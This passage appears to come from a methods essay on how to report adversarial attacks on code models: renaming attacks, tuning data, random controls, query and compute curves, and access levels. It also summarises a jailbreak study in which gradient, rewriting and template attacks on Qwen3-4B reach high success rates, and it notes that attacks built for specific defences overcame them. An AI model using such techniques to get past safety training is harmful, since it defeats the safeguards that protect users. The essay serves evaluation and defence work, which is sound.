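Choosing an attack's settings on the test programs makes it look stronger than it is, so the form should name the data used to tune cutoffs and limits, including those of the attacks used for comparison. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* compares its attack, ALERT, with MHM. To set MHM's iteration limit, the paper ran it on 5 per cent of the test data for vulnerability detection, or about 137 functions. More than 95 per cent of MHM's successes came within 100 iterations, so that became the limit. The paper describes no such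 check for clone detection or authorship attribution, where MHM may have needed more iterations.

Readers need the selection rule and k to know whether a success rate comes from one try or the best of many. They also need the random seeds, because a single run may be lucky. For the Java-small model, the STRATA paper gives F1 scores of 23.1 and 23.5 for the same frequency-based attack. That 0.4-point difference is as large as some of the gaps between its rankings.

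Finally, the tester should list the programs excluded from the count. Springer and colleagues report two results for the same attack on Java-small. When they dropped methods without local variables, the model kept 62.6 per cent of its F1 under attack. When they included those methods unedited, it kept 77.2 per cent. The two results are consistent if the model scores about 56 on the dropped methods and 36.9 on the rest. Including these easier methods therefore makes the model look more robust.

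### Five attacks on one form

In this table, "not stated" means that the paper's description of its experimental set-up doesn't give the detail. The DAMP column covers renaming attacks that try to make code2vec give any wrong answer, and the STRATA columns cover the Java models.

| Entry | DAMP | ALERT | STRATA by frequency | STRATA across datasets | GraphCodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and split of ranking data | Program under attack | Program under attack | Victim's training set | Training set of another Java model | Victim's training set |
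| Size | 1 program | 1 program | 700,000 to 16 million methods | 700,000 to 16 million methods | 528 to 90,102 examples |
| Labels | That program's label | That program's label | Only to choose n | To train a surrogate and choose n | None |
| Visible outputs | All, plus gradients | Label and confidence | Predicted names, only to choose n | None from the victim | Label and probabilities |
| Calls for preparation | None | None | Not stated; about 40,000 for each n tried | None to the victim | Not stated; at least one per training example |
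| Calls per program | Up to 6 renamed versions, by calculation | Charted on a normalised scale | None | None | Up to 2,000, or 100 seconds |
| Data used for tuning | Not stated | Not stated for ALERT; 5% of one test set for MHM | The final test methods | The final test methods | Not stated |
| Selection rule and k | Best 2 names at each of 2 steps; choice of variable not stated | 30 most similar names, then greedy and genetic search | Random draw from the top 1,800 to 10,000 | Random draw from the top 1,800 to 10,000 | One pattern at a time; text and formula disagree on the rule |
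| Random seeds | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Programs excluded | Wrong predictions; methods without variables; number left not stated | Wrong predictions; programs without local variables | Methods without local variables | Methods without local variables | Not stated |

The papers describe ALERT, the frequency-based version of STRATA, and GraphCodeAttack as black-box attacks. The attacks use ranking data that ranges from one program to 16 million methods, and two of the three use the victim model's training set.

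Most of the gaps could be filled with one sentence. Failing to report which data was used for tuning matters more, since it could hide an unfair comparison. For example, Yefet and colleagues gave DAMP three steps against one of their C# models and ten against the other, because the second needed ten to bring the success rate closer to those of the other models. They don't state which programs they used to determine that it needed ten.

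### Controls that make attacks comparable

Every test should include random edits from the same pool, with the same number of tries. Yefet and colleagues did this for DAMP, and also tried a ranking of names by their counts in the training set. These are the success rates for causing any wrong answer from code2vec:

| How the attacker picks the name | Renaming a variable | Adding an unused variable |
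|---|---|---|
| At random | 66% | 45% |
| By training-set counts | 46% | 16% |
| By gradient (DAMP) | 94% | 78% |

The ranking by counts did worse than no ranking at all. Without the random names, its 46 per cent might have looked like evidence that counts help an attacker. (The paper defines this ranking only for attacks that aim at a chosen wrong answer and doesn't explain how it worked here, which may be part of the problem.)

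Against the same control, DAMP's gradient helped more on GGNN, one of the C# models, than on code2vec, although the attack succeeded less often on GGNN. DAMP fooled GGNN 42 per cent of the time, and random changes to a name's characters fooled it 4 per cent of the time, so the gradient added 38 points. It added 28 points on code2vec.

Random edits should also have the same form and size as the edits under test. A name made of one repeated word needs a random repeated word as its control, and inserted code needs random code of similar length.

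All the attacks in a comparison should have the same ranking data and the same number of calls, including calls made during preparation. If some attacks can't use a dataset, the tester can run the data-based attack a second time with a random order in place of its ranking. Limits in seconds are a poor substitute for limits in calls. Nguyen and colleagues stopped each attack after 100 seconds on a desktop computer with one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. A faster card would allow more calls in that time and perhaps a higher success rate.

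The programs used for ranking, tuning and the final test should come from separate projects. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed 149 papers on AI for code, list leakage between training and test data among the field's recurring problems. An attacker may still have the victim's training set if the threat model allows it, but the final test programs should not be used to choose anything.

The tester could then answer most questions about data and queries with two curves. For the first, the tester ranks the edits using 0, 50, 500, 5,000 and all of the examples, with several random subsets at each size, and plots the success rate against the number of examples. With no examples, the ranking is random, so the curve starts at the random control. STRATA comes closest to such a curve, with counts from three datasets of different sizes, but the length of the list changed along with the data.

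The second curve plots success against queries, and the tester can get it from a single run. Let t_i be the number of calls the attack makes before program i first gets a wrong answer, and N the number of programs. The success rate with a budget of q calls is

S(q) = (number of programs with t_i ≤ q) / N

Suppose an attack is run on five programs with a limit of 1,000 calls per program, and it succeeds on four of them, after 8, 40, 150 and 900 calls. Its success rate is 40 per cent at 100 calls and 80 per cent at 1,000. One run is enough to calculate both rates if the attack behaves the same way whatever its limit. ALERT, for example, would make the same first 100 calls with a limit of 100 or 1,000. An attack that plans around its limit needs a separate run for each limit.

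### Measuring computation instead of calls

One call can take far more computation than another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring an attacker's effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. The paper studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give harmful answers it should refuse.

Running a transformer with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and computing a gradient takes about twice as many again. For each limit of λ steps, Ehghaghi and colleagues record the share of attempts that succeed within λ steps and the average number of operations spent so far. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve. They summarise it with two numbers:

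- The compute needed to reach a chosen success rate, here 50 per cent.
- The average efficiency, which is the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of compute. (As printed, this formula gives the curve's average height, a pure number, although the results list it per trillion operations.)

One study compared three attacks: one that follows gradients, one in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, and one that uses fixed templates. Against one model without safety training, all three succeeded every time within ten steps. A table of those success rates would not show how much the attacks differed in computation. Reaching a 50 per cent success rate took 59.3 trillion operations with gradients, 11.2 trillion with rewriting and 9.2 trillion with templates.

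The method partly carries over to code edits, since many code models are transformers and the curve works for any attack that proceeds in steps. It would also include computation that query counts leave out. CodeBERT has about 125 million parameters, so one call with 512 tokens takes about 0.13 trillion operations. ALERT makes 1,946 calls on average, which take about 250 trillion operations. It also runs the base model to propose names and compare them with the original. For a program whose variables occur a total of 20 times, with 60 candidates for each occurrence, this takes about 1,220 more runs of a model of the same size. These runs do not count as queries, but they would add about 60 per cent to the computation.

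Several parts of the accounting would have to change:

- Jailbreak tests need a judge, a model that decides whether an answer is harmful. An attacker on a code classifier only has to compare two labels. But somebody has to check that the edited program behaves as before, and compiling and testing it doesn't show up as model operations.
- The accounting has no entry for preparation, so collecting code, counting names and training a surrogate would appear to be free. The tester could add the cost of preparation divided by the number of programs attacked.
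- The formula 2NL doesn't suit code2vec. Most of its roughly 350 million parameters sit in tables of learned vectors, and the model reads only a few rows at a time.
- The owner of a closed model may not publish its size. The price of a call is then a better measure.

The judge also makes the published totals hard to interpret. By the formula, the smallest model in the study needs at most 0.3 trillion operations to generate an answer, while one run of the judge needs about 29 to 35 trillion. Judging would then account for almost all the compute used in the cheapest attacks. However, the reported total for reaching 50 per cent with templates on that model is 8.2 trillion, less than a single run of the judge, so the formula and the results are inconsistent.

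Even with these changes, reporting computation can't replace the entries on access. STRATA needs very little computation but uses up to 16 million methods, and calls are the scarce resource for the annotator.

### One strong attacker or several access levels

Testing against one attacker with full access is simple and avoids guessing what real attackers know. Carlini and colleagues favour it in their guidelines because a defence should hold up even when the attacker understands it. In their survey, Yang and colleagues describe white-box attacks as a way to test models under extreme settings and check whether defences work. A 2025 study cited by Ehghaghi and colleagues supports this caution. Attacks designed for each of 12 recent defences had success rates above 90 per cent, although the original tests had reported almost no failures.

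A counterargument is that real attackers rarely compute gradients, so a gradient attack measures a danger that few owners face. Ehghaghi and colleagues expect attackers to have limited resources and to choose attacks by their return on effort. They draw on a tradition in computer security that measures a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. On a language model with seven billion parameters, the gradient attack needed about 18 times as much computation as templates to reach 50 per cent. An attacker who could get the same result from a template would have little reason to compute gradients. However, this is inferred from the effort required, not from records of what attackers have done. The argument is also weaker for small code models, where gradients take little computation. Yefet and colleagues report that DAMP's whole search takes a few seconds at most.

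Full access also doesn't guarantee the most damaging attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and a version with extra safety training. These are the success rates within ten steps:

| Model | Gradients (full access) | Rewriting (queries only) | Templates (queries only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| With extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

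A tester who ran only the gradient attack would conclude that the safety training had made the model weaker, while one who ran only the rewriting attack would conclude that it had helped. The gradient attack ran for only ten steps, which is short for a gradient search and may explain the 36 per cent. But an attacker with full access to Qwen3-4B can also send rewritten prompts, so that attacker's success rate is at least 98 per cent. A full-access test is conservative only if it counts every success that an attacker with less access achieves.

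Whether to test one attacker or several should depend on the claim. If a developer claims a model is robust in general, the test should use the strongest attacker and include the weaker attacks. If an owner claims a particular secret or limit protects the model, the tester needs two runs that differ only in that item. The query curve shows how much a cap on calls protects the model. Running the same attack with the victim's counts and with public counts shows how much secrecy about the training data protects it.

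Testing every access level would take too long. An attacker may have any of the seven items listed in the first section, which gives 128 combinations even if each item is either present or absent. Starting with full access and removing one item at a time takes only eight runs.

Removing items one at a time can miss items that substitute for each other. In the STRATA experiments on Java-large, counts from the training data worked almost as well for the attacker as the model's own vectors. Hiding only the parameters would therefore reduce the attack's damage by just 2.8 F1 points, and hiding only the counts would not reduce it at all, because the attacker could still use the vectors. Hiding both would reduce it by 12.8 points. The tester should also remove items together when they could substitute for each other.
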